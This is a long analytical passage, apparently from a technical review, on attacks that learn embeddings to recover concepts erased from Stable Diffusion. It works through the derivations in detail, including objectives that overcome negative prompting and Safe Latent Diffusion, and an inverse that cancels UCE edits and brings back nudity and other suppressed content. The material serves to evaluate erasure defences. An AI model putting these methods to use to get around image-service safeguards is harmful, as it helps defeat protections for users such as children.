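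Forget-Me-Not was designed to change the cross-attention layers, but Pham and colleagues changed those layers only for styles, using just five training steps. For objects, people and nudity, they changed the layers outside cross-attention. This can also reduce the attention to a word, because those layers shape the queries that the model computes from the picture. But the model compares the same queries with every word in the prompt, so this version may disturb other concepts. Forget-Me-Not's developers had released scripts only for people's likenesses and gave no training details, so Pham and colleagues adjusted the length of training and the learning rate until the named concept disappeared.

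### Objects, people and styles

The table shows recognition rates on prompts that name the concept, then the rates under attack. The best and worst classes exclude cassette players, which the classifier recognized in only 6.4% of the original model's attempts to generate them.

| Method | Ten object classes, average | Best recovery | Worst recovery | Two actors, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% → 60.1% | Parachute, 94.2% | Golf ball, 28.6% | 0.4% → 60.7% |
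| UCE | 2.9% → 59.4% | French horn, 99.4% | Golf ball, 18.6% | 0.0% → 62.3% |
| Concept ablation | 0.04% → 45.5% | Parachute, 92.4% | Chain saw, 17.8% | 1.9% → 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% → 44.6% | Parachute, 93.4% | Church and English springer, 0.0% | 0.3% → 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% → 40.3% | French horn, 87.0% | Chain saw, 2.0% | 4.8% → 67.1% |
| Original model | 77.9% | – | – | 90.9% |

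The attack recovered parachutes in at least 78.6% of images under all five methods. Golf balls were hard to recover from ESD, UCE and concept ablation, but the attack recovered them in 74.4% of images under Forget-Me-Not. The outcome depends on the combination of method and class, so testing a single class could mislead a developer about how well a method works.

The attack did better on the actors than on the objects for every method, most clearly for concept ablation and Selective Amnesia. But the detector also recognized the actors more often in the original model's images. Pham and colleagues also ran the search for 5,000 steps on people and only 1,000 on objects, so some of the weaker object results might improve with a longer search.

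For styles, Pham and colleagues report an overall average rating of 1.31 for the erased models and 3.85 for the same models under attack. The rating under attack is higher than the one for the original model's images. The rating rose from 1.47 to 3.84 with concept ablation, from 1.43 to 3.66 with Forget-Me-Not, and from 1.12 to 3.55 with Selective Amnesia.

In a similar, earlier test, Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 participants to rate whether an image was by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works by that artist averaged 3.85, and works by a different artist with a similar style averaged 3.16. The questions differ a little, so the comparison is rough, but the attack's pictures scored about as well as real works can be expected to. Because the right artist and a similar one scored so close together, a rating of 3.6 is weak evidence that the model reproduced one particular painter's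 style rather than a similar painter's.

Some of the seven methods did not fully erase a concept even when the prompt named it, although Pham and colleagues state that all seven are effective in that case. After Selective Amnesia, the prompt "a photo of a church" still produced recognizable churches in 56.2% of images, so the attack recovered little by raising the rate to 65.6%. After Forget-Me-Not, 22.6% of images still showed golf balls when the prompt named them.

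Later work found more exceptions without learned embeddings. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasure methods that work on simple prompts work less well when the prompt combines the concept with other things. When the researchers erased a broad category, its subcategories still appeared in more than 80% of cases.

### The nudity count

For nudity, Pham and colleagues report 99.75 detected body parts for the original model, and averages of 26.21 for the seven erased models and 170.93 for those models under attack. These numbers seem very small for 4,703 images, and appear to be averages over the eight body-part categories in the paper's charts, which include feet, bellies and armpits. Multiplying them by eight gives 798 detections for the original model, about 210 after erasure and about 1,367 under attack.

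The 798 is close to the 796 that Gandikota and colleagues reported for the same model and prompts. They described the 796 as a number of images, but it was probably a number of body parts, since Pham and colleagues found exposed body parts in only 382 images.

The attacked models and the original were given different prompts, so the rise above 99.75 does not show that the attacked models had become more prone to nudity than the original. The original model received the I2P prompts unchanged, and most of them did not lead to nudity (the 382 images are about 8% of the total). Under attack, every prompt began with a token trained to produce nudity. A fair comparison would add a similar token to the original model's prompts, which would presumably raise its count too. The figures do show that the erased models could still produce what the detector looks for, though 1,367 detections in 4,703 images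 means that at least 70% of the images contained none.

Results also varied widely around the average. Under attack, total detections rose from 100 to about 2,020 for concept ablation, from 15 to about 417 for Forget-Me-Not, and from 20 to 40 for Selective Amnesia. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was not effective against Selective Amnesia.

### Were the methods "fully circumvented"?

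Pham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all seven methods can be "fully circumvented". Pham, Marshall and colleagues were more cautious in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Models*, the web page for an early version of the study. They answered the question of whether erasure works with "sort of", then gave a longer answer that begins "Not really".

The complete table of object results, in Pham and colleagues' preprint, supports the cautious wording. Without cassette players, it has 45 pairings of a weight-changing method and a class. In 30 of them, the attack reached at least half of the original model's recognition rate. In five it stayed below 10%:

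- Forget-Me-Not on churches and English springers (both 0.0%) and on chain saws (0.2%)
- Selective Amnesia on chain saws (2.0%) and English springers (8.2%)

These cases are less visible in the conference version, whose main text covers only ESD, UCE and the two steering methods. The average for objects across those four methods rises from 13.68% to 68.8% under attack. The preprint's average across all seven methods rises from 9.89% to 57.94%. Both averages are correct, but the higher one leaves out the three methods on which the attack did worst.

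Pham and colleagues respond to the failures by arguing that the resistant models were damaged in general. They show pictures that these models made for the prompt "A painting in the style of Van Gogh", which have visible flaws and lack the style, and argue that such models would be of little use in practice. This objection is reasonable, because a model that can no longer draw much of anything will resist every attack without having successfully erased a concept.

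But sample pictures cannot establish that the damage explains the resistance. The resistant models would have to be clearly more damaged than the models that failed, which were also damaged. When Gandikota and colleagues erased one Imagenette class with ESD-u, average recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Bui erased five of the ten classes and tested the other five. The original model scored 78.0% on the tested classes, compared with 44.2% after concept ablation, 41.2% after ESD and 23.4% after UCE. UCE's score rose to 62.1% when it was given those five classes to preserve. The attack recovered many objects from all three methods, so heavy damage does not by itself make a model resistant.

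Pham and colleagues themselves trained the resistant models, which were the object versions of Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia. They used settings that the developers had not chosen and replaced every class with kangaroos. Bui's experiments suggest that this was a poor choice, because replacing a concept with something unrelated erased it well but harmed other concepts, while a closely related replacement erased it well and did little harm. Kumari and colleagues also recommend a replacement that is similar to the target or includes it, but Pham and colleagues used kangaroos for concept ablation too. The damage they observed may therefore come partly from their own settings. The attack's failures on churches and chain saws are also poor evidence that Forget-Me-Not or Selective Amnesia would resist it when used as the developers intended.

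Selective Amnesia's result on nudity is harder to explain away, because Pham and colleagues used the developers' own script. They again report that the model had become worse at unrelated concepts, but they didn't measure by how much. They also used the developers' script for the two actors, and there the method clearly failed, as recognition rose from 4.8% to 67.1%.

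## How did it defeat methods that only steer sampling?

Pham and colleagues also attacked two methods that leave the weights unchanged, negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). Ordinary textual inversion failed against both, so the attack needed a separate objective for each. With these objectives, it recovered objects more often than it had from any of the methods that change the weights.

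### Negative prompting

As *VSF* (2025) recounts, the user community found that a model under classifier-free guidance avoids whatever description takes the place of the empty prompt. Let $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_s$ be the denoiser's predictions with an empty prompt, the user's prompt and the unwanted concept. In this notation, ordinary guidance and negative prompting are

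$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+\alpha(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing),\qquad \tilde\epsilon_{\mathrm{NP}}=\epsilon_s+\alpha(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_s).$$

At the common guidance scale of 7.5, the second rule works out to $7.5\,\epsilon_p-6.5\,\epsilon_s$, so the unwanted concept enters with a large minus sign.

However, as *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) points out, the rule uses the negative prompt twice, as the starting point and as the reference for the difference. This weakens the rule when the user asks for the unwanted concept by name. In the earlier example, the prediction is 0.20 with an empty prompt and 0.30 with the user's prompt, here "church", and ordinary guidance turns these into 0.95. If "church" is also the negative prompt, the difference is zero and the result is 0.30, the prediction for "church" without exaggeration. This probably explains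 why negative prompting suppressed objects least well of the seven methods in Pham and colleagues' tests, where the classifier still recognized the named object in 28.6% of its images.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, had two further objections to negative prompting. It always changes the picture a great deal, and a service that uses it for safety can no longer offer it to users as a creative tool. Their method keeps the empty prompt as the starting point and subtracts a separate safety term $\gamma_k$ at sampling step $k$:

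$$\tilde\epsilon_{\mathrm{SLD}}=\epsilon_\varnothing+\alpha(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing-\gamma_k),\qquad \gamma_k=\mu\,(\epsilon_s-\epsilon_\varnothing)+s_m\nu_k.$$

The factor $\mu$ takes a separate value for each number in the latent:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;s\,|\epsilon_p-\epsilon_s|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon_p-\epsilon_s<\lambda,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ decides where in the latent the safeguard acts, and the scale $s$ is so large that $\mu$ is usually 1 wherever it is not 0. (Schramowski and colleagues print a maximum where this formula has a minimum, but they describe the factor as clipped, and the code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a version of their software, caps it at 1.)

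The last part, $s_m\nu_k$, is momentum. The program starts with $\nu_0=0$ and updates it by $\nu_{k+1}=\beta\nu_k+(1-\beta)\gamma_k$, so the safety term grows where it keeps pointing in the same direction. During a warm-up period, the program accumulates momentum but does not yet subtract anything, so that the overall composition can form undisturbed. Each step needs three predictions from the denoiser, one more than ordinary guidance.

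When the prompt names the concept, $\epsilon_p$ is close to $\epsilon_s$. With $\mu=1$ and no momentum, SLD's result is then close to the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ (0.20 in the church example). Negative prompting instead gives a result close to the prediction for "church".

Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings and tested them on I2P, which they built for this purpose. They generated ten images per prompt and used a broad list of unwanted content as the concept. The table shows the share of images that at least one of two classifiers labeled inappropriate, along with FID, for which lower is better.

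| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale $s$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$ | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% | – |
| SLD-Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| SLD-Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| SLD-Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| SLD-Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

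The 9% for SLD-Max is about the rate at which the classifiers raise false alarms, so little inappropriate content may have remained.

### Why ordinary textual inversion failed

Textual inversion trains on the model's unguided noise prediction. This was enough against ESD, which edits the model's weights. A steering method's safeguard acts only during image generation, when the sampler combines several predictions. Textual inversion therefore finds the same kind of embedding it would find on an unprotected model.

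Such an embedding has roughly the same effect as the word "church". If $\epsilon_*$, the prediction with the learned embedding, is close to $\epsilon_s$, negative prompting cancels the guidance as it does for the word, and SLD subtracts nearly everything the embedding contributed. More training would not help, because a better fit to the photographs would not offset the safeguard.

### The altered objective for negative prompting

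Pham and colleagues instead trained the embedding so that the safeguarded prediction matches the prediction that ordinary guidance would give for the erased concept:

$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert\,\epsilon_\varnothing+\alpha(\epsilon_s-\epsilon_\varnothing)\;-\;\big(\epsilon_s+\alpha(\epsilon_*-\epsilon_s)\big)\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

Only $\epsilon_*$ depends on the embedding $v$. (The formula in their preprint has the erased concept in place of the learned embedding, so as printed it contains nothing to optimize. The conference version corrects this.) Setting the difference to zero and solving for $\epsilon_*$ gives

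$$\epsilon_*=\epsilon_\varnothing+\Big(2-\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)(\epsilon_s-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the factor is about 1.87, so the learned embedding must move the prediction almost twice as far as the word does. In the church example, the embedding must produce about 0.387, compared with 0.30 for the word. Negative prompting then gives 0.30 + 7.5 × 0.087 ≈ 0.95, the same value that ordinary guidance gives for "church".

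This objective no longer includes the true noise. The example photographs still supply the noisy latents on which the program compares predictions, but the target comes from the model's own predictions when given the concept's name. The attacker is looking for a stronger version of a word that still represents the concept in the model. After ESD or UCE, the name no longer gives a useful target, so the attacker has to learn from the photographs.

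### Adapting the objective to SLD

For SLD, the same idea gives a simpler condition. When the safeguarded prediction $\epsilon_\varnothing+\alpha(\epsilon_*-\epsilon_\varnothing-\gamma_k)$ equals the ordinary guided prediction for the concept, everything cancels except

$$\epsilon_*=\epsilon_s+\gamma_k.$$

The embedding has to supply the word's prediction plus whatever the safeguard is about to subtract. This is difficult because the amount subtracted changes with the embedding itself, through the threshold, and with all earlier sampling steps, through the momentum.

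Calculating the momentum exactly would require running through the earlier steps and storing their safety terms, which takes a lot of GPU memory. Pham and colleagues therefore approximated it from a subset of timesteps. For each photograph, the program picks a range of timesteps, starts with zero momentum, and moves through the range in equal jumps, updating the safety term as it goes. They used 35 timesteps, apparently within a window of 90 out of the 1,000, and processed one image at a time instead of four. They found that more memory allowed a better approximation and a more effective attack.

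The approximation also replaces the sampler's path. During generation, each latent comes from the previous step, including the safeguard's effect on that step. In the attack's pseudocode, the training latents are noisy versions of a real photograph. The learned embedding can therefore match the safety term well in training but less well when the model generates a picture from pure noise.

### How much the attack recovered

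The table uses the same tests as for the weight-changing methods, and again leaves cassette players out of the best and worst classes.

| Method | Ten object classes, average | Best recovery | Worst recovery | Two actors, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 28.6% → 76.2% | French horn, 99.0% | Tench, 72.6% | 44.7% → 73.2% |
| SLD-Medium | 23.0% → 79.5% | Golf ball, 98.8% | Church, 72.0% | 5.0% → 72.3% |
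| Original model | 77.9% | – | – | 90.9% |

Recovery was also much more consistent across classes than for the weight-changing methods. All nine classes reached at least 72%, whereas the attack on Forget-Me-Not recovered no churches. If the attack works as designed, recovery should be consistently close to the original model's rate, because the objective's target is the original model's own guided prediction. The actors are a partial exception, at about 18 percentage points below the original model.

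Even before the attack, SLD-Medium failed to suppress some objects reliably. When the prompt named the object, golf balls still appeared in 60.2% of images and parachutes in 52.8%. The ten warm-up steps may be partly responsible, since a large round shape can form before the safeguard starts to act. Chain saws appeared in only 0.8% of images before the attack, but in 86.6% after it.

For nudity, Pham and colleagues show results for the two steering methods only in charts, but the other numbers they report allow a rough calculation. Across ESD, UCE, negative prompting and SLD-Medium, the average number of detected body parts rose from about 330 to about 1,770 when prompts began with a trained token.

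### From SLD-Weak to SLD-Max

Pham and colleagues call SLD the hardest of the seven methods to circumvent. This seems to contradict the table, where SLD-Medium has the highest recovery rate for objects of any method. The remark makes sense only for the stronger settings. They report that the attack overcame SLD-Weak, SLD-Medium and, in most cases, SLD-Strong, while SLD-Max resisted it most. They support this ranking with sample pictures in painting styles, not recognition rates, so how much SLD-Max resists is uncertain.

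The formulas predict a ranking of this kind. Let $d=\epsilon_s-\epsilon_\varnothing$ be the contribution of the concept's name, and suppose that $d$ is constant across steps and $\mu=1$. Momentum then makes the safety term grow toward $d/(1-s_m)$. For SLD-Max this is $2d$, so the embedding has to contribute $3d$, three times as much as the name. For SLD-Medium it has to contribute about $2.4d$, and only where the safeguard acts.

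The threshold adds to the difference between SLD-Medium and SLD-Max. SLD-Medium switches the safeguard off for any number in the latent where the learned embedding's prediction exceeds the concept's by 0.01 or more. An embedding that exaggerates the concept will exceed this threshold in many places, so it doesn't have to outweigh the safeguard's correction there. SLD-Max has a threshold of 1.0, which the difference between two noise predictions would rarely reach, and it has no warm-up period to exploit.

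The drawback of SLD-Max is that it changes the picture more. Pham and colleagues note that it can entirely transform what an image shows. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that it probably departs from their aim of keeping changes minimal, and that it often behaves like negative prompting. The two methods are similar because, with $\mu=1$ everywhere and no momentum, SLD becomes $\epsilon_\varnothing+\alpha(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_s)$, which differs from negative prompting only in its first term.

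Schramowski and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SLD does not sacrifice quality. In their user study, 63.6% of judgments rated SLD-Max's image at least as good as the unprotected one, and 60.6% rated it at least as faithful to the prompt. But FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, and an image can be attractive and match its prompt while looking nothing like the one the model would have produced without SLD. These tests also used ordinary prompts and the broad safety list, so they do not measure the damage when a developer uses SLD-Max to suppress a single object or style.

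### Where the attack would matter

Pham and colleagues' rule against changing the weights still allows an attacker who has the weights to switch the steering off, which makes training an embedding unnecessary. The attacker can remove a negative prompt by leaving one argument empty. According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documentation, setting SLD's safety scale below 1 disables SLD, and the user can also rewrite the list of unwanted concepts. Schramowski and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the direction of the guidance to produce mainly inappropriate images.

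The recovery also doesn't reveal anything hidden in the weights, because both safeguards have to compute $\epsilon_s$ at every step and so depend on the model's knowledge of the concept, as Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge for SLD. Results for steering methods should therefore be kept separate from results for methods that are supposed to remove the concept. Pham and colleagues' average of 68.8% for objects combines both kinds, and the average for ESD and UCE alone is 59.8%.

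The attack is useful when a company runs the sampler on its own servers and lets users upload learned embeddings, for example to add their own pet or product to the model's vocabulary. Users then cannot switch off the steering, but they can upload a vector that overcomes it. If the company uses a public model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, an attacker can train that vector on their own copy of the weights. They would need to know or guess the safeguard, but perhaps not its exact settings. Pham and colleagues report that embeddings trained with SLD-Max's settings worked against SLD-Medium.

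A service that accepts only typed text is not exposed to this attack, because users cannot enter an embedding directly. It would still have to withstand hard prompts. A service that accepts embeddings can also screen the finished images, which Schramowski and colleagues recommend alongside SLD for sensitive uses such as services for children. Such a filter examines the image itself, so an embedding trained only to offset the steering would not necessarily get past it.

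## Why does an erased model answer to a new embedding, and what does that prove?

Pham and colleagues explain the success of their attack with a hypothesis they call input filtering. It holds that erasure changes how the model responds to certain inputs, mainly the concept's name and similar phrases, but leaves the model able to draw the concept. An embedding that the erasure did not cover can then still produce it. For UCE, which rewrites cross-attention matrices with a formula, simple algebra supports the hypothesis. For methods that fine-tune the denoiser, only experiments support it, and they have to rule out the possibility that the search for an embedding might teach the model the concept instead of finding it there.

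### The input-filtering hypothesis

Pham and colleagues put the idea in terms of probabilities. Let $P(x\mid y)$ be the probability that the model produces the image $x$ when it receives the input $y$. The overall probability of the image is then an average over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs:

$$P(x)=\sum_y P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

One possible explanation is that existing methods lower $P(x\mid y)$, the probability of generating image $x$ from input $y$, for only certain inputs. If $x$ is a picture of a church, an erasure lowers its probability for "a photo of a church" but may leave it unchanged for many other inputs. Ideally, an erasure would lower $P(x)$ directly, but nobody can calculate it in practice.

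Even a low $P(x)$ would not stop an attacker, though. An embedding that ordinary users never enter has a weight $P(y)$ of almost zero, so it adds almost nothing to the average even if it produces a church every time. To stop concept inversion, a developer has to make $P(x\mid y)$ small for every input an attacker could find, which is much harder than making $P(x)$ small.

A model can stop drawing an object when given its name and still be able to draw it. Bui trained a model to draw something else when the prompt names an object, but to draw the object as before when a learned prompt is added to the name, so that a developer could restore access later. With the name alone, ResNet-50 failed to find the erased object in 99.5% of images. With the learned prompt added, it found the object in 72.0%, close to the original model's 78.0%. Unlike the usual erasure methods, Bui's training rewarded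 the model for keeping the ability, so the experiment shows only that input filtering is possible.

### Why UCE leaves the ability in place

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose RECE, a defence built on UCE. They write UCE's objective with an extra term, $\lambda_2\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$, which penalizes any change to the original matrix $W_0$. The solution has the form $W=W_0M$, with

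$$M=\Big(A+\sum_{c_i\in E}c_i^{*}c_i^{T}\Big)\Big(A+\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{T}\Big)^{-1},\qquad A=\lambda_2 I+\lambda_1\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{T}.$$

As before, $E$ lists the encoded names to erase, $c_i^*$ is the replacement for $c_i$, and $P$ lists the concepts to preserve. The matrix $A$ combines the preserved concepts, weighted by $\lambda_1$, with the penalty, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each product such as $c_ic_i^T$ is a 768 by 768 matrix. *Empty SPACE* points out that the penalty also guarantees that the inverse exists. Without it, the second bracket would have an inverse only if the two lists together contained 768 linearly independent vectors.

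$M$ does not depend on the original matrix $W_0$, so it is the same for every cross-attention layer and for both keys and values. The edited model computes $W_0(Mc)$ instead of $W_0c$. UCE therefore has the same effect as applying one fixed linear transformation to the text encoder's output and leaving the denoiser unchanged.

If $M$ has an inverse, an attacker can cancel it by supplying $M^{-1}c$ in place of $c$:

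$$W\,M^{-1}c=W_0\,M\,M^{-1}c=W_0\,c.$$

Applying this to all 77 text vectors gives every layer its original keys and values. UCE changes nothing else, so the formula alone implies that the denoiser predicts exactly the noise the original model would have predicted for "church".

Gong and colleagues derive such a vector by comparing the edited matrices with the original ones, which are public. They look for a vector $c'$ that produces nearly the same keys and values in the edited model as $c$ did in the original:

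$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i\big\lVert W_i\,c'-W_{0,i}\,c\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert_2^2,$$

where $i$ runs over all the key and value matrices. The last term penalizes long vectors. Statisticians call a least-squares fit with this kind of penalty ridge regression, and setting the gradient to zero gives its solution:

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i W_i^{T}W_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{T}W_{0,i}\Big)c.$$

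Gong and colleagues derive the vector in order to erase it too, and they penalize its length so that erasing it does less harm to other concepts. They say only that the new keys and values closely resemble the old ones, but substituting $W_i=W_{0,i}M$ without the penalty ($\lambda=0$) reduces their formula to the exact solution, $c'=M^{-1}c$. The erased concept returns in their sample images with and without the penalty, although they give no success rate for the derived vectors.

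### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that text vectors have only two numbers and that the model has a single text matrix. The original matrix is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. Let (1, 0) stand for "church" and (0, 1) for "castle". The developer redirects "church" to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two, and preserves "castle". Without the penalty, UCE can meet both conditions exactly:

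$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is the new output for "church" and the second is the output for "castle". An input $(x, y)$ now gives the output $(0.5x,\;0.5x+y)$. To get the old output for "church", (1, 0), the attacker needs $x=2$ and $y=-1$, which is twice "church" minus "castle". Doubling "church" makes up for the halving, and subtracting "castle" removes what the edit mixed in. This input is a valid vector, even though nobody could type it as a word.

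The ridge formula gives the same answer when $\lambda=0$. When $\lambda=0.1$, it gives a shorter input, about (1.34, −0.61), whose output is (0.67, 0.06). This output points almost exactly in the "church" direction, at two-thirds of the original strength.

Now suppose that the developer redirects "church" all the way to "castle", (0, 1). The matrix becomes

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

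and every input gives an output of the form $(0,\;x+y)$. The first number is always zero, so no input can restore "church". The matrix is singular, meaning that it has no inverse, and the ridge formula returns (0, 0) for any positive $\lambda$. In this small model the edit has destroyed the information.

However, the real edit needs the penalty. With $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.1$, the values Gong and colleagues use, the same redirection leaves one-eleventh of "church" in place, and the input (11, −10) restores the concept completely.

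| "Church" redirected to | Output for the input (x, y) | Input that restores (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), no penalty | (0.5x, 0.5x + y) | (2, −1) |
| (0, 1), with penalty | (0.09x, 0.91x + y) | (11, −10) |
| (0, 1), no penalty | (0, x + y) | None |

The penalty that makes the edit computable therefore also tends to leave an input that recovers the erased concept, though that input may be extreme. If the vector for "church" were ten times as long, the penalty would preserve only about a thousandth of it, and the attacker would need a far more extreme input. Even with the penalty, $M$ can be singular by coincidence.

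### What the example leaves out

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 32 key and value matrices, which make up 2.23% of the denoiser's weights. None is square. The smallest turn 768 numbers into 320, which loses information, and the largest turn 768 into 1,280. Together they have 24,960 outputs, but an attacker trying to restore them all can choose only 768 numbers, so there is normally no exact solution. UCE is an exception because all its edited matrices share the factor $M$. ESD-x and concept ablation train each layer's matrices separately, so for them the ridge formula gives only the best compromise between layers.

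The formula doesn't help against ESD-u. ESD-u leaves the key and value matrices unchanged, so the vector that reproduces the old keys and values is the encoded word "church", which no longer produces a church in the erased model. Concept inversion still recovered many objects from ESD-u. The search evidently found encoded sentences that the altered layers still handled well, but no formula predicts that such sentences exist. Pham and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why such different methods all behave like input filters. A likely reason is that the methods all work from prompts or embeddings that stand for the concept, and their developers want everything else to change as little as possible.

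The example also leaves out the text encoder. The vector $c'$ belongs at the encoder's output, where someone who runs the model's code can insert it directly. Concept inversion learns a token embedding at the encoder's input, and there may be no embedding that produces $c'$. The encoder normalizes its outputs, so it cannot produce very long vectors. Gandikota and colleagues calculate the UCE edit from the last token of a concept's name, but $M$ then acts on all 77 text vectors. The attacker's single learned embedding affects its own position and all later ones together, and cannot set each of them separately.

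These limits may explain why the attack on UCE recovered French horns in 99.4% of images but golf balls in only 18.6%. If $M$ had an inverse in both cases, the denoiser was still fully able to draw both objects. The difference would then come from how easily the search could reach suitable vectors through the encoder, and the low rate for golf balls would not mean that the edit had removed them more thoroughly than French horns.

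Some methods edit the text encoder. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2024) trains only the encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. The method uses four images of the concept and adjusts the encoder to raise the noise-prediction error on them. Training stops after a few seconds, before other concepts change much. The denoiser can still generate the concept, so restoring the original encoder brings it back.

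### How many embeddings does one concept have?

If erasure blocks only some inputs, how many would a developer have to block? Nguyen and colleagues investigated this in the concept-ablation experiment described earlier. Erasing one learned embedding also disabled others with a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more, but not new ones at 0.3 to 0.4.

They concluded that a concept corresponds to a subspace (all the weighted sums of a few vectors), and that an erasure also covers embeddings whose similarity to the erased subspace exceeds 0.6. But the threshold could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, because the embeddings they report were either above 0.6 and erased, or below 0.4 and still working.

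To test the idea, they ran textual inversion, erased the resulting embedding with concept ablation, and searched again, several times over. This gave a series of embeddings $x_1, x_2, x_3,\dots$, each of which could produce the concept. They then measured how close each later embedding lay to the subspace of the first $t$:

$$c_{tj}=\cos\!\Big(x_j,\;S_t\big(S_t^{T}S_t\big)^{-1}S_t^{T}x_j\Big),\qquad S_t=[x_1,\dots,x_t],\quad j>t.$$

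The second vector inside the cosine is the point in the subspace nearest to $x_j$. An embedding can be fairly far from each vector in a set and still lie close to the subspace they span. For example, if three vectors are perpendicular to one another and a fourth has a similarity of 0.35 to each, its similarity to their subspace is $0.35\times\sqrt3\approx0.61$. With two of the vectors, it is 0.49. Learned embeddings are not perpendicular, but Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that the average similarity exceeded 0.6 once the subspace contained three embeddings. A random vector would have a similarity of only about 0.06 to a three-dimensional subspace.

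By their rule, erasing the first three embeddings together should stop the attack, while erasing only two should not. They tested both cases using the second stage of STEREO, a defence that erases several learned embeddings at once, and ran concept inversion again after each. The attack succeeded 85.32% of the time with two embeddings erased and 3.21% of the time with three.

This large drop fits the prediction. The same subspace also seems to contain hard prompts. Nguyen and colleagues compared encoded prompts at the end-of-text position, and the prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk found had a similarity of 0.78 to the subspace of the three learned embeddings. This may be why UnlearnDiffAtk almost always failed on the same models.

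The success rates, though, are averages over only a few concepts. And if all the searches started from the word "toy", as in the rest of the study, that shared starting point would explain some of the similarity between the embeddings.

Another experiment in the supplement is hard to reconcile with a simple 0.6 rule. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a single central embedding whose keys and values were as close as possible to those of all three learned embeddings. Its similarity to each of them exceeded 0.6, and erasing it with concept ablation disabled all three, but the model was still vulnerable to new searches. Erasing the three together with STEREO's second stage may have worked because it also covered their weighted sums, or because that stage changes the model more than concept ablation does. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the two experiments used different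 erasure methods.

How long the series can continue depends on the concept. The supplement's sample images clearly show the concept for embeddings from the first four rounds. By the fifth round, golf balls, Van Gogh's style and Grumpy Cat seem to be gone, while some other concepts remain. But after the first three embeddings were erased together, the later ones stopped working too, including those that still carried information about the concept. A concept seems to occupy only a few of the 768 dimensions in the space of possible embeddings.

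### Could the attack be teaching the concept?

The hypothesis assumes that a recovered concept was in the model all along. A single embedding is too small to store many pictures, but it might cause the denoiser to combine other concepts it has already learned. If erasure removed the concept of a church but left those of towers, stone walls and arched windows, the model might still combine these into a passable church.

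Nguyen and colleagues suggest that textual inversion reconstructs the target from information the model retains about closely related concepts. On this account, the attack neither teaches the model anything from scratch nor simply finds an intact concept.

 

Pham and colleagues tested for this with the two controls mentioned earlier, which their preprint describes in more detail. The first compared a model trained on all ten MNIST digits with one trained without the digit 0. The second used the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four film characters. The researchers searched LAION-5B, the collection behind the model's training data, for images similar to each character. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, Gwen Stacy only a few times, and Spiderman 2099 not at all. In both controls, textual inversion worked worse for concepts that were rare or absent in the training data.

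The evidence consists of sample images and doesn't measure how much worse the results are. The film characters also differ in more than frequency. Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 may be harder to draw than Sonic, and both wear variants of a costume that the model already generates well. The MNIST experiment is better controlled because the two models differ only in their training data.

The same worry is more serious for attacks that search for the starting noise instead of an embedding, because the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, enough to carry much of a specific picture. *TINA+* (2026) warns that even a random diffusion model can appear to produce a concept when the雑noise is found by the standard method of working back from an image, so resemblance alone is weak evidence. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) checked for this problem by cutting a church image into patches, shuffling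 them, and searching for starting noise that would reproduce the shuffled picture. The reconstruction was less accurate than for a normal church image, and the starting noise was less probable. The paper takes this as a sign that its measurements still carried information about the concept, even though the search is very powerful.

Concept inversion is less prone to this problem. It trains only 768 numbers. The tester then generates hundreds of images from fresh random noise, so the embedding has to work from many starting points it was never fitted to.

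### Trying the embedding in the original model

Pham and colleagues also tested embeddings learned on erased models in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. In their sample images, which cover four erasure methods (ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia and SLD-Medium), the embeddings produced Van Gogh's style in the original model too.

In their preprint, Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure merely remaps the concept to new embeddings. In the conference version, they write that the erased models suppress the concept for its usual text, but that other embeddings that produce it in the original model still work. The later wording fits the result better. If erasure had moved Van Gogh's style to a new place, we wouldn't expect an embedding for that place to produce the style in the original model. An embedding that works in both models probably described the style before the erasure, and the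 erasure missed it.

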